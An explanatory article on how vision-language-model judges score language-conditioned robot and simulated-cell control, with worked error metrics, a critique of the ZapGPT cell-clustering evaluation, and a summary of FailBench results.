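# Checking a model-based judge of language-conditioned control: does its score track the intended outcome or only the description?

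## Language-conditioned control and the judges that score it

Language-conditioned control means steering a physical or simulated system with instructions in ordinary words. For example, a person types "put the cup on the plate" and a robot arm moves in response. The controller, which roboticists call a policy, turns the words into movements. The system is usually a robot arm, but it can also be a simulated swarm or living tissue, where the controller applies an intervention instead of moving joints.

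After a controller attempts an instruction, someone has to decide whether it succeeded. For a single task, such as putting a cup on a plate, an engineer can write a rule that checks whether the cup's centre is within a few centimetres of the plate's centre and the gripper is open. A system that accepts any sentence would need a new rule for every sentence, so many groups now use a second model, the judge, to score attempts. The judge is usually a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. It receives the instruction and some record of the attempt, and returns a score. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 such methods for robots alone. Researchers may use the score to train the controller or report it in a paper as a success rate. In either case, it matters whether the score tracks what happened to the cup or only how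 well the images seem to match the instruction.

### From intention to score

Suppose someone wants a cup to stand upright and unbroken on a plate. The intended outcome is that wish, stated so that someone could check it without the judge. The instruction "Put the cup on the plate" leaves out "upright" and "unbroken". Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that language can leave the physical details of a task open, especially when the task is long or has many parts.

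The controller then acts on the words. It may pick up the wrong cup, or set the right one on a saucer beside the plate, even when every grasp and release goes smoothly. A sensible action can also fail to have its effect. The fingers may close on air, or the cup may roll off the plate as the arm withdraws.

The judge receives only evidence of the outcome, such as a few frames, a video, a plot or a text. From a low camera, a cup behind a plate can look as if it is on the plate. In the real-robot videos that Liang and colleagues labelled, over a third of the single camera views gave partial or insufficient evidence for judging the task. Some facts can't be seen on camera, such as how hard the gripper squeezed. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that robot judges are too generous, and consider whether missing senses such as touch and sound explain this. They answer that people catch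 the same failures without those signals. That is a fair reply for spills and collisions, which anyone can see, but not for failures that are hard to see, such as a hairline crack.

Finally, the judge can misread good evidence. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robotics data. For the instruction "pull the drawer out", the model gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper failed to take hold and the drawer stayed closed, and 2 out of 5 to an attempt that opened the drawer. When the researchers prompted it to describe the failed attempt, the model described fingers closing around the handle and pulling, as normally happens in such a scene.

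The judge causes only this last error, but its score combines that error with all the earlier losses, so a reader can't tell from the score which step the trouble began at.

### What the different judges compute

The simplest judges compare two lists of numbers. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, has one encoder for text and one for images, and each turns its input into a vector, an embedding, in the same space. Write g(l) for the embedding of the instruction l and f(o) for the embedding of an image o. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

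score(l, o) = g(l) · f(o) / (‖g(l)‖ ‖f(o)‖)

The cosine similarity between an image vector and a text vector is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train a simulated humanoid from prompts such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The formula doesn't directly measure contact or support. A cup held a centimetre above a plate looks nearly the same as a cup resting on it, so the cosine should be nearly the same too. The score also depends heavily on appearance. In MountainCar, a toy problem in which a car must climb a hill, the researchers could train a controller only after adding realistic textures to the car and the hill, even though the task was unchanged.

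*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) describes a way to turn the cosine into a yes-or-no reward. A softmax converts the scores for a list of candidate instructions into probabilities, and the controller is rewarded only if the correct instruction's probability exceeds a threshold. The result therefore depends on the other instructions in the list. "Put the cup on the plate" will easily outscore "open the drawer", but less easily "hold the cup over the plate". The method in *RoboCLIP* (2023) embeds the video of a whole attempt and gives a single similarity score as the reward at the end. Zhang and colleagues regard raw scores from off-the-shelf models as a semantic prior, not a calibrated reward. A cosine of 0.3 does not mean that the task is 30 per cent done, or that it has a 30 per cent chance of being done.

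A different approach is to put the question to the model outright: did the robot do it? Luo (2024), in *Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection*, did this with a small fine-tuned model and found that it coped better with rewording than with changes in what the camera showed. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, skips the written answer and reads the model's raw outputs for the two words "true" and "false". Leaving aside a fixed offset on each, the score is

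p = exp(z_true / T) / (exp(z_true / T) + exp(z_false / T))

where T, a constant set to 0.9 after tuning on separate data, makes the probabilities more or less extreme. The result estimates the probability that the robot had completed the instruction by the end of the attempt. It is no measure of how close the robot came.

Measuring how close an outcome came to the goal requires a graded scale. On the scale used by Lee and colleagues, which runs from 1 to 5, a 1 means no change relevant to the goal, a 3 means good progress with a major requirement or several requirements violated, a 4 means a single minor requirement was missed, and a 5 means everything was satisfied. Whether a cup lying on its side earns a 3 or a 4 depends on whether somebody has declared "upright" a minor requirement.

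Other judges return a progress value for every frame, so the controller gets feedback before the attempt ends. Their weakness is that they are trained mostly on successful demonstrations. A common label for frame t of a T-frame demonstration is t/T. Because progress increases with time in a successful demonstration, a model can fit these labels by learning to track elapsed time instead of the task. ReWiND adds videos played backwards as artificial failures, which helps, but some real failures, such as a cup slipping, do not look like a reversed video. Liang and colleagues tested judges on attempts in which the task went backwards or was never finished. On most of these attempts, the scores from nearly two thirds of the judges followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task.

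Preference judges compare two attempts and pick the better one, even when both fail. Many learn a hidden utility u for each attempt and use the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that A beats B at 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B))). This probability depends only on the difference between the utilities, so adding ten to every utility changes no prediction, and no value of u marks success.

Models that produce any of these outputs can be fine-tuned on robot attempts with known verdicts. General-purpose robot reward models, such as those of Lee and colleagues, are made this way. The gain from fine-tuning may not extend beyond the training data. Chen's fine-tuned model clearly outperformed the unadapted model on a robot type included in that data, but showed no improvement on unfamiliar laboratories and robots.

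### What the score is for

How a score is used determines whether false positives (failures scored as successes) or false negatives (successes scored as failures) do more harm.

In reinforcement learning, the score serves as a reward, and the controller learns to repeat whatever scored well. In an evolutionary search, it serves as a fitness value, as in ZapGPT, a system that steers simulated cells with instructions such as "form a cluster". False positives do the most harm in both, because both methods select for high scores, even mistaken ones. If holding the cup above the plate earns full marks and is easier than letting go cleanly, the controller will learn to hold it there. False negatives mostly slow the learning down. As Liang and colleagues point out, the fidelity a score needs grows with the optimization pressure on it.

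A judge can be less accurate when it is used to filter data. It sorts recorded attempts, and those it judges good become training examples for the next controller. A false positive adds a failure to the examples, while a false negative only wastes a recording, which matters little if recordings are plentiful. The filter also needs only a rough ordering, which current judges can supply. In tests by Liang and colleagues, three good judges each ranked the attempts, and the top tenth of each ranking held about twice the share of full successes that a random selection would.

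A judge's false positives raise the reported success rate and its false negatives lower it, so the two errors partly cancel. If a controller succeeds in 5 of 100 attempts, and the judge recognises every success but also passes one failure in ten, the judge will pass the 5 successes and, on average, 9.5 of the 95 failures. The reported success rate will then average 14.5 per cent instead of 5. False positives distort the rate more when successes are rare, and false negatives distort it more when the controller nearly always succeeds.

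A robot can also use the score during a task to decide whether to try again. After a false positive, it moves on too early and may, for example, pour tea where there is no cup. After a false negative, it repeats a finished job, which is harmless for some jobs but not for others, such as pouring tea.

### Tracking the outcome, tracking only the description

Two attempts to put a cup on a plate can end in nearly the same last frame, even though the cup is on the plate in one and just behind it in the other. The evidence may then seem to fit the description equally well in both. A judge's score tracks the intended outcome if, over many such pairs, it is higher for the attempt in which that outcome occurred. It tracks only the description if it is high whenever the evidence seems to fit the description, whether or not the outcome occurred.

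In symbols, let Y be 1 if the intended outcome occurred and 0 if it did not, let M stand for how well the evidence seems to fit the words, and let S be the score. The score tracks only the description when, at every level of M,

P(S | M, Y = 1) = P(S | M, Y = 0)

so that, once M is known, the outcome makes no further difference to the score. This is the pure case, and a real judge will usually fall somewhere between it and perfect tracking.

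On ordinary attempts M and Y rise and fall together, because a cup that looks as if it is on the plate usually is. A score that tracks only the description will therefore agree with the outcome most of the time, so a high rate of agreement on these attempts can't show which of the two the judge tracks. Testing that requires attempts in which appearance and outcome differ. Liang and colleagues collected four kinds: motion without the intended effect, a smooth placement in the wrong spot, a result that the robot achieved and then lost, and an attempt whose decisive moment the camera missed. None of the 27 judges they tested handled all four.

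The definition also applies to the judge and its evidence together. If the camera image is the same whether the cup is on the plate or behind it, no judge can tell the two outcomes apart.

The definition of a false positive is harder to apply when the instruction leaves out something the person wanted. Suppose a robot told to put a cup on a plate lays it on its side, and the judge gives full marks. The score fits the instruction, but the intended outcome did not occur, so this counts as a false positive. The instruction is at fault, but a controller trained on this score will still learn to lay cups on their sides. That is a reason to write down the intended outcome, with everything that matters in it, before anyone runs an attempt. It also helps to distinguish such cases from plain misjudgment. Tian and colleagues show a robot spilling some nuts while pouring them onto a plate, and two of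 the three judges kept raising their scores. The instruction did not mention spilling, because people take it for granted that nothing should spill. In another of their examples, the wording was not at fault, since the instruction did say that the lid must not collide with the bowl. The lid hit the bowl, and all three judges still gave high scores.

The intended outcome can also occur by accident, as when the arm bumps the table and the cup slides onto the plate. A score that tracks the outcome should still be high, but it would be a mistake to infer from this that the controller can put cups on plates. If the manner matters, the intended outcome should specify it ("the robot lifts the cup and sets it down"). If only the result matters, evaluators should measure how often it occurs with no control at all, since a simulated swarm, for example, may drift into a cluster on its own.

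In the last case, the goal is only an appearance. In the kneeling task of Rocamonde and colleagues, a humanoid that looks like it is kneeling from all sides is kneeling. Tracking the description is therefore the same as tracking the outcome, and no pair of attempts could separate the two, except where a single camera angle makes the pose look better than it is. Their best controller for this prompt succeeded in all of the 100 attempts that a human rater labelled. This is good evidence about poses, but it is little evidence about tasks such as putting a cup on a plate, where the result can look right when it is wrong.

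### Counting the errors

Ten hypothetical attempts at "put the cup on the plate" can illustrate the usual measures. The judge scores each attempt between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a verdict of success.

| Attempt | What happened | Outcome | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cup upright in the middle of the plate | success | 0.95 | success |
| 2 | Cup upright, a little off centre | success | 0.90 | success |
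| 3 | Cup upright near the rim | success | 0.70 | success |
| 4 | Cup upright, but the arm hides it from the camera | success | 0.30 | failure (false negative) |
| 5 | Gripper still holds the cup above the plate | failure | 0.85 | success (false positive) |
| 6 | Cup behind the plate, apparently on it | failure | 0.60 | success (false positive) |
| 7 | Cup beside the plate | failure | 0.40 | failure |
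| 8 | Cup on the floor | failure | 0.20 | failure |
| 9 | Robot moved a bowl instead | failure | 0.15 | failure |
| 10 | Gripper never touched the cup | failure | 0.10 | failure |

The judge got seven of the ten right, an accuracy of 0.7, but a judge that answered "failure" every time would reach 0.6 because six of the ten were failures. Balanced accuracy removes the advantage of always giving the more common answer. It averages the share of successes judged correctly (3 of 4, or 0.75) and the share of failures judged correctly (4 of 6, or 0.67), which gives 0.71 for this judge. The judge that always answers "failure" gets 0 on successes and 1 on failures, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as guessing.

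Unlike balanced accuracy, AUC does not depend on the cutoff between success and failure. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Four successes and six failures make 24 pairs. Attempts 1 and 2 outscore all six failures, attempt 3 outscores five, and attempt 4 outscores three. The success therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, for an AUC of 0.83. A score with no information would have an AUC of 0.5.

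Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.88 removes both false positives, makes attempt 3 a second false negative, and raises balanced accuracy to 0.75. AUC does not change. But the reported success rate drops from 5 in 10 to 2 in 10, while the true rate is 4 in 10, so the higher threshold gives a worse estimate of how often the robot succeeds despite its better balanced accuracy. The higher threshold is still the better choice for filtering data, because both attempts that pass it are real successes.

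Attempts 5 and 6 are the failures that look like successes. Without them the AUC would be 0.94, and a random test set of ordinary attempts may well contain very few like them.

Calculating any of these figures also requires the "Outcome" column, which someone has to fill in. For one of his test sets, Chen had a single person label 200 robot videos from public collections. The outcome was too ambiguous to call in 65 of them, and the reported accuracy covers the other 135.

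## A worked case: simulated cells told to cluster or scatter

In a simulation, the "Outcome" column is easy to fill in because the computer stores the position of every object. In *ZapGPT*, Le, Erickson and colleagues (2025) steered simulated cells with sentences, had a vision-language model score the results, and checked the scores by measuring how far apart the cells were. They concluded that the score tracks real spatial structure. Their evidence supports this fairly well for instructions to cluster but poorly for instructions to scatter.

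### From a sentence to a force field

The simulation places 50 round cells at random positions in a square box, 500 pixels on a side. Nearby cells push each other away, which prevents overlap, and a force field pushes each cell in a direction that depends on its position. The field is a coarse grid of arrows (2 × 2, 5 × 5 or 10 × 10), which the program interpolates to cover the whole box. It stays the same throughout a run, typically 500 time steps. The cells never receive the instruction, so it can affect them only through the arrows.

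The controller produces the arrows in two steps. A ready-made sentence encoder turns the instruction into a list of 384 numbers, and a neural network expands that list into the grid, tending to give neighbouring arrows similar directions. The choice of encoder matters because a controller can hardly respond differently to two instructions if its inputs for them are nearly the same. BERT, an older language model that the group had used before, gave similar numbers to instructions with opposite meanings.

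At the end of a run, the program draws the cells as dots and sends the picture to the judge, a vision-language model from Mistral AI. It quotes the instruction in the prompt and has the judge briefly describe how the dots are distributed and rate how well the image matches the user's goal, from 0.0 to 1.0. The judge sees neither the starting positions nor anything that happened in between.

That number is the fitness value in an evolutionary search. In each of 50 generations, the search starts with five controllers and makes fifteen new ones, each by mixing the weights of two parents and adding random noise. It then runs and scores all twenty and keeps the best five. One search therefore takes about 1,000 judged simulations. Le and colleagues ran 30 searches with different random seeds for each of three grid sizes, which gave them 90 evolved controllers. All the searches used the same instruction,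 "form a cluster".

The scores rose significantly between the first and last generations at every grid size. Selection would have raised them even if they did not reflect what the cells did, so the researchers needed a measurement of the cells' behavior that did not depend on the judge.

### An earlier judge that read the metric off a graph

They used mean pairwise distance, the distance between two cells averaged over every pair in the box. It falls when cells gather and, with some exceptions, rises when they spread. Le, Erikson and colleagues (2025) had used the same metric in a very different role in the first version of the system, published a few months earlier in *Giving Simulated Cells a Voice*.

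That version had 100 cells and a smaller judge, Moondream2, which could answer only "clustering" or "scattering". The program scored each run 1 if the judge's word matched the instruction and 0 if it didn't, then averaged the scores over 30 runs. In the first experiments, the judge's only picture was a line graph of mean pairwise distance over time, where a falling line meant "clustering". Because the graph plotted an engineered metric, agreement between the judge and that metric could show only that the model can tell a falling line from a rising one. The researchers had already confirmed that it could, using artificial plots.

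Later experiments added a second picture showing the final positions of the cells with the arrows of the force field drawn over them. The arrows are also a problem because, if they all point to the middle, a model may answer "clustering" whether or not the cells went there.

The judge in *ZapGPT* is shown only dots, which is an improvement because it makes the distance an independent check on the score. But the new prompt may invite agreement, because the judge is told the goal and then asked whether the picture meets it. The old question offered both words and left the program to compare the answer with the instruction, so it didn't indicate which answer the researchers hoped for.

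In the first version, when the judge saw only the distance graph, evolution raised the fitness at every grid size. Le and colleagues noted that falling distances do not guarantee a single cluster, so they added the picture of final positions. On the 5 × 5 grid, the combined fitness then improved, but the score for final positions stayed poor, so the cells were apparently moving closer together without forming one group. A different search method, a genetic algorithm, did better.

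There is also a slip in the formula that the earlier paper prints:

D = (1 / (N(N − 1))) Σ_{i<j} |x_i − x_j|

Here N is the number of cells and x_i is the position of cell i. The sum counts each pair once, and N cells make N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the formula gives half the mean distance. The numerator should be 2 instead of 1. This factor cancels in any comparison between the start and end of a run, so it doesn't change the conclusions. It matters only for comparing absolute values, such as those calculated below, with values from the group's code.

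### Scores and distances side by side

*ZapGPT* reports two checks of the judge's score against the distance between cells. For each grid size, Le and colleagues took the seeds with the best and worst final scores and ran each controller 30 times on "form a cluster". With the best seeds, mean pairwise distance fell significantly at all three grid sizes. The worst seeds produced little or inconsistent change, with an average close to zero on the 5 × 5 grid.

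The second check used eight instructions that had not been part of the evolution, four about clustering and four about scattering. The researchers gave each to their best controller, ran 30 simulations, had the same judge score the final pictures, and compared the distances at the start and the end.

| Instruction | Mean score | Standard deviation | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble the cells | 0.897 | 0.073 | fell |
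| Bring all agents into a cluster | 0.673 | 0.222 | fell |
| Can you organize the objects into one cluster | 0.950 | 0.000 | fell |
| Clustering | 0.920 | 0.047 | fell |
| Could the objects be scattered away | 0.937 | 0.035 | rose |
| Drift apart from one another | 0.927 | 0.063 | no significant rise |
| Scatter apart | 0.692 | 0.267 | rose |
| Scattering | 0.767 | 0.218 | rose |

In seven of the eight rows, the distance changed in the instructed direction. This is much better evidence than the scores alone, because the judge was never given distances, yet a search using only its scores found a controller that moves cells together.

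However, the scores do not follow the distances from row to row. "Drift apart from one another" has the second-highest score of the four scattering instructions but is the only one without a significant rise in distance. "Bring all agents into a cluster" has the lowest score in the table, although the distance fell.

The judge may not be at fault in either case. Suppose that in some runs of "Bring all agents into a cluster" the cells ended up in two or three clumps. The mean distance would fall, but the cells would not all be in one cluster, so a low score for those runs would be right. The large standard deviation is consistent with this, since it means that the judge rated some of the 30 pictures much higher than others. Comparing the score with the arrangement run by run would show whether the low scores went to the pictures with several clumps. For "Drift apart from one another", the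 explanation depends on what mean pairwise distance can detect, which is rather little in the case of scattering.

### Weak points in the inference

Le and colleagues tested whether the scores for each instruction were typically above 0.5, and found that they were for all eight instructions. But 0.5 has no special meaning on this scale. Nobody knows how the judge would score a picture of cells that haven't been exposed to a field, and a judge that gave every picture 0.9 would easily pass the test. The problem is worst for the scattering instructions, because the cells start at random positions and so already look scattered. The instruction "drift apart" requires a change, but a judge that sees only the final picture can't distinguish cells that drifted apart from cells that stayed where they were.

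The row with a standard deviation of zero shows how little the test requires. The judge gave all 30 pictures a score of 0.950, to three decimal places, and the test returns the paper's p-value, 2.16 × 10⁻⁸, for any 30 identical values above 0.5. The pictures themselves may have been nearly identical, because the field for a given instruction is always the same and a strong one could move the cells to nearly the same place from any start. Or the judge may tend to give 0.95 whenever this question comes with a picture that has a clump in it. The score can't distinguish between these explanations, but scoring a few pictures of two or three clumps with the same instruction probably could.

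The same model served as judge during the evolution and in the tests afterwards. If it has a consistent bias, such as scoring pictures higher when the dots are near the middle, both the search and the tests will favor controllers that produce such pictures. This concern is stronger for clustering than for scattering, because the search never selected a controller for its scores on a scattering instruction. But the distances give independent support for the clustering result.

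The comparison of best and worst seeds is weaker evidence of a correlation between score and spatial structure than Le and colleagues take it to be, because it covers only six of the 90 controllers, chosen for their extreme scores. Even a crude judge can tell a tight ball of dots from an even spread. Most of a search's decisions are between controllers that are close in quality, and the six extreme cases don't test whether the judge can rank those. Plotting final score against change in distance for all 30 seeds at each grid size would show whether the relation holds in the middle of the range. This would need no new evolution, since the other 84 controllers already exist.

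The controller may scatter cells without having learned to invert the meaning of its instruction. It received only one sentence during the search, so the search did not select for how it responded to any other. Sentences close to "form a cluster" in the encoder's space should produce a similar field, and cells should gather. Sentences further away will produce some other field, and in a closed box many fields push cells against the walls. That would raise the distance for "scattering", and it might do the same for "play some music".

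### How mean pairwise distance misleads

According to MathWorks' *How Far Apart Are Two Random Points in a Square?* (2017), two random points in a square of side 1 are 0.5214 apart on average. In a box of side 500, this is about 261, so the average distance between cells in *ZapGPT* should start near that value.

Now suppose that the field drives half of the cells into one corner and half into the corner next to it. A cell's partner in a random pair is then in the same corner half the time, at a distance of roughly 0, and in the other corner half the time, at a distance of 500:

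½ × 0 + ½ × 500 = 250

The box has gone from an even spread to two tight clumps with nothing between them, and the metric has hardly moved. With equal groups in all four corners, a quarter of the partners are in the same corner, half are in a neighbouring corner, and a quarter are in the opposite corner, 707 away along the diagonal:

¼ × 0 + ½ × 500 + ¼ × 707 = 427

(With exactly 50 cells, and no cell paired with itself, the two results are 255 and 435. Real groups also take up some space, which lowers both by about 5 per cent.)

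Le and colleagues report that under scattering instructions the cells often went to the corners and edges and formed several clumps there. They attribute this to the walls and do not count it as a failure of the controller. The walls limit how far apart the cells can move, but they don't force them into clumps. The box has room for 49 cells on a 7 × 7 grid, each about 71 units from its nearest neighbours, which would be an excellent scatter. The mean pairwise distance of that grid is 263 units, almost the same as at the random start, while four clumps in the corners would score much higher. Mean pairwise distance is therefore poor evidence of whether the cells scattered, both when it rose significantly and when it did not, as under "drift apart".

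At least three final states would fit the result for "drift apart". The cells may have spread out evenly, in which case the judge was right and the metric failed to detect the change. They may have stayed about where they were, in which case the judge gave a high score even though little had changed. Or they may have collected in two neighbouring corners, in which case the judge was wrong about the final state as well. The mean pairwise distances for these three states are about 263, 261 and 250, respectively.

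The metric is more useful for clustering, but it can still fall sharply when the cells have not formed a cluster. Two clumps 250 units apart, with no cells between them, have a mean pairwise distance of about 128, half the starting value. A uniform wind that blows every cell straight against the right-hand wall leaves the cells in a line, with a mean distance of about 167. Either fall would count as highly significant.

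### A better metric

The trouble comes from averaging over all pairs, most of which are far apart. Nearest-neighbour distance uses only the closest cell to each cell. For points scattered at random with density ρ, Dixon (2002) gives its expected value as

E(W) = 1 / (2√ρ)

where W is the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour. With 50 cells in a 500 by 500 box, ρ is 0.0002 and the expected distance is about 35 units. Cells near a wall have fewer neighbours, which raises the average, and a correction that Dixon reports brings it to about 38. The mean for a single random layout of 50 cells varies around this with a standard deviation of about 3, so a value of 25 or 50 would be hard to put down to chance.

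The table below also gives the number of separate groups. One workable rule for counting them is that two cells belong to the same group if their centres are within 20 units of each other, or if a chain of cells spaced that closely connects them. This treats the cells as circles of radius 5, their size in the earlier version.

| Final arrangement | Mean pairwise distance | Mean nearest-neighbour distance | Groups |
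|---|---|---|---|
| One tight cluster | about 35 | 10 | 1 |
| Random spread | 261 | 38 | about 45 |
| Even 7 × 7 grid (49 cells) | 263 | 71 | 49 |
| Two adjacent corners | 250 | 10 | 2 |
| Four corners | 427 | 10 | 4 |

Mean pairwise distance could not separate the three explanations for "drift apart", but they now predict 71, 38 and 10. A researcher with the final positions from those 30 runs could choose between them in a few minutes.

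Nearest-neighbour distance is the same for one cluster, two clumps and four, as the third column shows, so the number of groups is needed as well. Dixon also describes patterns in which a few tight patches and some widely scattered points average out to the value for a random layout. In this box, 28 clumped cells with neighbours 10 units away and 22 scattered cells with neighbours about 73 units away would have a mean of about 38. The share of cells in the largest group would reveal the clump.

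Simulation is safer than a formula for comparing the cells' layout with chance. Dixon points out that nearest-neighbour distances are not independent, because if A is the nearest neighbour of B, then B is often the nearest neighbour of A. Cells also have a size, so their centres can't be closer than one diameter, and a formula for points will make them look more regular than they are. Simulating several hundred random layouts of non-overlapping circles in the same box accounts for both problems and for the walls. The R function *clarkevans.test* provides a ready-made test of this kind for points. Its index is the observed mean nearest-neighbour distance divided by the value expected for a random layout, so a result below 1 indicates clustering and one above 1 indicates regular spacing.

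An evaluator can use these measures to state the intended outcomes in advance. "Form a cluster" might mean that at least 45 of the 50 cells end in one group. "Scatter" might mean that the mean nearest-neighbour distance ends higher than it would with no field. Checking this requires running the simulation with no field as well.

### The missing runs

Switching the field off is the simplest control. Each of the 30 starting layouts would run twice, once with the controller's field and once without, and the judge would score both final pictures against the same instruction. Because the two runs share a start, any consistent difference between them comes from the field. For the nine instructions in the study, including "form a cluster", this would add 270 judgments to the roughly 90,000 made during the evolution. The same group later worked with living xenobots, small moving constructs made of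 frog cells, but lacked recordings of untreated ones. *Toward Controlling Biology with Language* (Le, Blackiston and colleagues, 2026) calls such controls the first requirement for future experiments.

The untreated run is a demanding comparison for scattering, because cells left alone are already spread out, but it is too easy for clustering. Almost any strong field will press cells together somewhere, as the wind example shows, so a controller may cluster cells better than no field does without having learned anything from the judge. A fairer comparison is a set of random fields of the same average strength, for instance from unevolved controllers. The first generation of each search provided a similar baseline for the score, but *ZapGPT* reports the change in distance only for evolved controllers.

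A third set of runs would give the evolved controller sentences unrelated to cell position. If "play some music" sends the cells to the corners as reliably as "scatter apart" does, the controller is only responding to scattering instructions as it would to any unfamiliar sentence. Scoring every final picture against every instruction would apply a similar check to the judge.

The first result to check would be the judge's score for untreated cells under "drift apart from one another". If that score is also about 0.93, the controller's 0.927 is no evidence that the controller did anything. If the untreated score is much lower, the judge's score reflects something in the treated pictures that mean pairwise distance doesn't capture, and the nearest-neighbour distances should show what it is.

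## Choosing what the judge sees and what it is asked

The judge in *ZapGPT* had no image of the starting positions, which it needed to score "drift apart". Such gaps are easy to find before an experiment. If they are found only afterwards, the scores have already been used to guide a search or reported in a paper. To find them beforehand, an evaluator lists the facts that determine success and checks that the evidence shows each one before writing the question.

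### Listing the facts and checking the evidence

The intended outcome of "put the cup on the plate" breaks down into about six facts.

| Fact | Evidence that shows it | Evidence that hides it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot moved the right cup | A sharp frame from the start and one from the end | Frames too coarse to tell the cups apart |
| The cup rests on the plate | A view from above, or two views from different angles | One low camera |
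| The gripper has let go | A frame from after the arm withdraws | A recording that ends while the fingers still surround the cup |
| The cup is upright | A clear side view | A view with the arm in front of the cup |
| The cup stays there | Frames from a few seconds later | A recording that stops at release |
| The cup is unbroken | A close-up, or inspection by hand | Almost any camera that covers the whole table |

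Staged failures test visibility better than frames of a successful attempt, where everything looks right anyway. Someone puts the cup behind the plate by hand, takes the frames that the judge would get, and compares them with frames of a cup on the plate. If a person can't see the difference, the camera has to move. For a task like this, staging one failure for each fact the judge has to check takes a few minutes.

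The last fact in the table, that the cup is unbroken, may be too expensive to film. The evaluator can then inspect a sample of cups by hand, or drop "unbroken" from the claim and report only how often the cup ended upright on the plate. If the question still includes "unbroken" without footage to show it, the judge may assume the cup is intact.

### Why a better model cannot supply a missing fact

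A success and a failure that leave identical frames get the same score, or the same spread of scores if the judge's answers vary from call to call. This limits how accurate any judge can be. Suppose that all successes look alike and that 30 per cent of failures look exactly like them. A judge that passes everything with that appearance is right about every success and 70 per cent of the failures, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.85. No judge can do better, and all the remaining errors are false positives. In general, the highest possible balanced accuracy is

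½ + ¼ Σ_e |P(e | Y = 1) − P(e | Y = 0)|

where e runs over everything the judge might receive, and Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The sum is 2 if successes and failures never look the same, which allows a perfect judge. It is 0 if the evidence carries no information about the outcome. A larger model or a better prompt can bring a judge closer to this limit, but only different evidence can raise the limit.

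Asking the judge the same question several times and taking the majority answer reduces random errors but makes consistent ones more frequent. *World-Gymnast* (2026), which describes a way to train robots inside a video model, uses the majority of five verdicts per attempt. If each verdict is wrong 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only about 6 per cent of the time. But if the frames mislead the judge so that each verdict is wrong 80 per cent of the time, also independently, the majority is wrong about 94 per cent of the time.

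When a judge errs, either the frames lacked the deciding fact or the judge misread them. To find out which, the evaluator gives a person the same frames in the same order, at the same size and with the same wording. The person should not have watched the attempt, since they could fill gaps from memory, and may answer "success", "failure" or "cannot tell". If the person is right where the judge was wrong, the judge misread the frames. If the person can't tell, the evaluator shows them the full recording from every camera. If the recording settles the matter, the selected frames left out the deciding fact, and sending other frames will fix the problem. Otherwise the recording never contained the fact, and the next experiment needs another camera or sensor.

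A judge may also be right about an attempt whose outcome the person can't tell. Its answer is then probably a guess based on how such scenes usually end, and it will be wrong when an attempt ends differently.

### Thirteen judges on fourteen collections

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 recorded robot attempts, 1,176 of them failures. The attempts came from 14 public collections, 12 of real robots and two simulated. The researchers kept each collection's labels, but checked about a quarter of the attempts and replaced those whose labels seemed wrong or ambiguous. About three quarters of the failures happened in ordinary operation. People staged the rest or created them afterwards, for example by editing a successful recording, which can leave traces that reveal the correct label.

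Each judge received the instruction and the recording and answered whether the task had succeeded. The table gives mean balanced accuracy over 13 collections, excluding the fourteenth because it contains only failures. It also gives balanced accuracy for two very different collections. One has simple tasks with staged errors in grasping and placing, and the other involves assembling and disassembling parts on a board, where success often depends on contact.

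| Judge | Kind | Mean | Staged errors | Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | general | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | general | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | general | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | general | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | general | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Guardian | failure detector | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B | failure detector | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
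| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | trained for robotics | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| ViFailback-8B | failure detector | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | trained for robotics | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking | general | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| RoboFAC-7B | failure detector | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | failure detector | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

The best single judge scored 0.76, misjudging about one attempt in four. A majority vote of the three strongest judges scored 0.78, but only 0.55 on assembly.

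The specialised failure detectors all scored below every general model except the smallest. Navasardyan and colleagues also tested the model each detector was fine-tuned from, using the same prompt and input, and every detector scored lower than its starting model. Two of the differences (0.002 and 0.003) are too small to mean anything, but the other three are between 0.04 and 0.09. Guardian beat its starting model on the two collections that its own developers had released (0.74 to 0.58, and 0.85 to 0.56), but on the other eleven it averaged 0.60, against 0.64 for the starting model. RoboFAC-7B called 28 of 30 successes failures. Its developers had reported 80.6 per cent accuracy, but a judge that always answered "failure" would have scored 79.7 per cent on their test set.

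Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that judges do well when the outcome shows in which object moved, and perform close to chance when it depends on contact. The scores are consistent with this, but the collections also differ in their robots, cameras and labelling. The researchers sorted errors into physical and semantic ones by inspecting a small share of them by hand, without a fixed protocol, and they claim no statistical support for the split. The scores also don't show whether judges of the assembly tasks misread the evidence or never had it. A fully seated peg and one that stops just short may differ by a few pixels or by none. Testing people on the same clips would show which explanation is right. Four of the collections also recorded force or sound, but none of the judges received those recordings.

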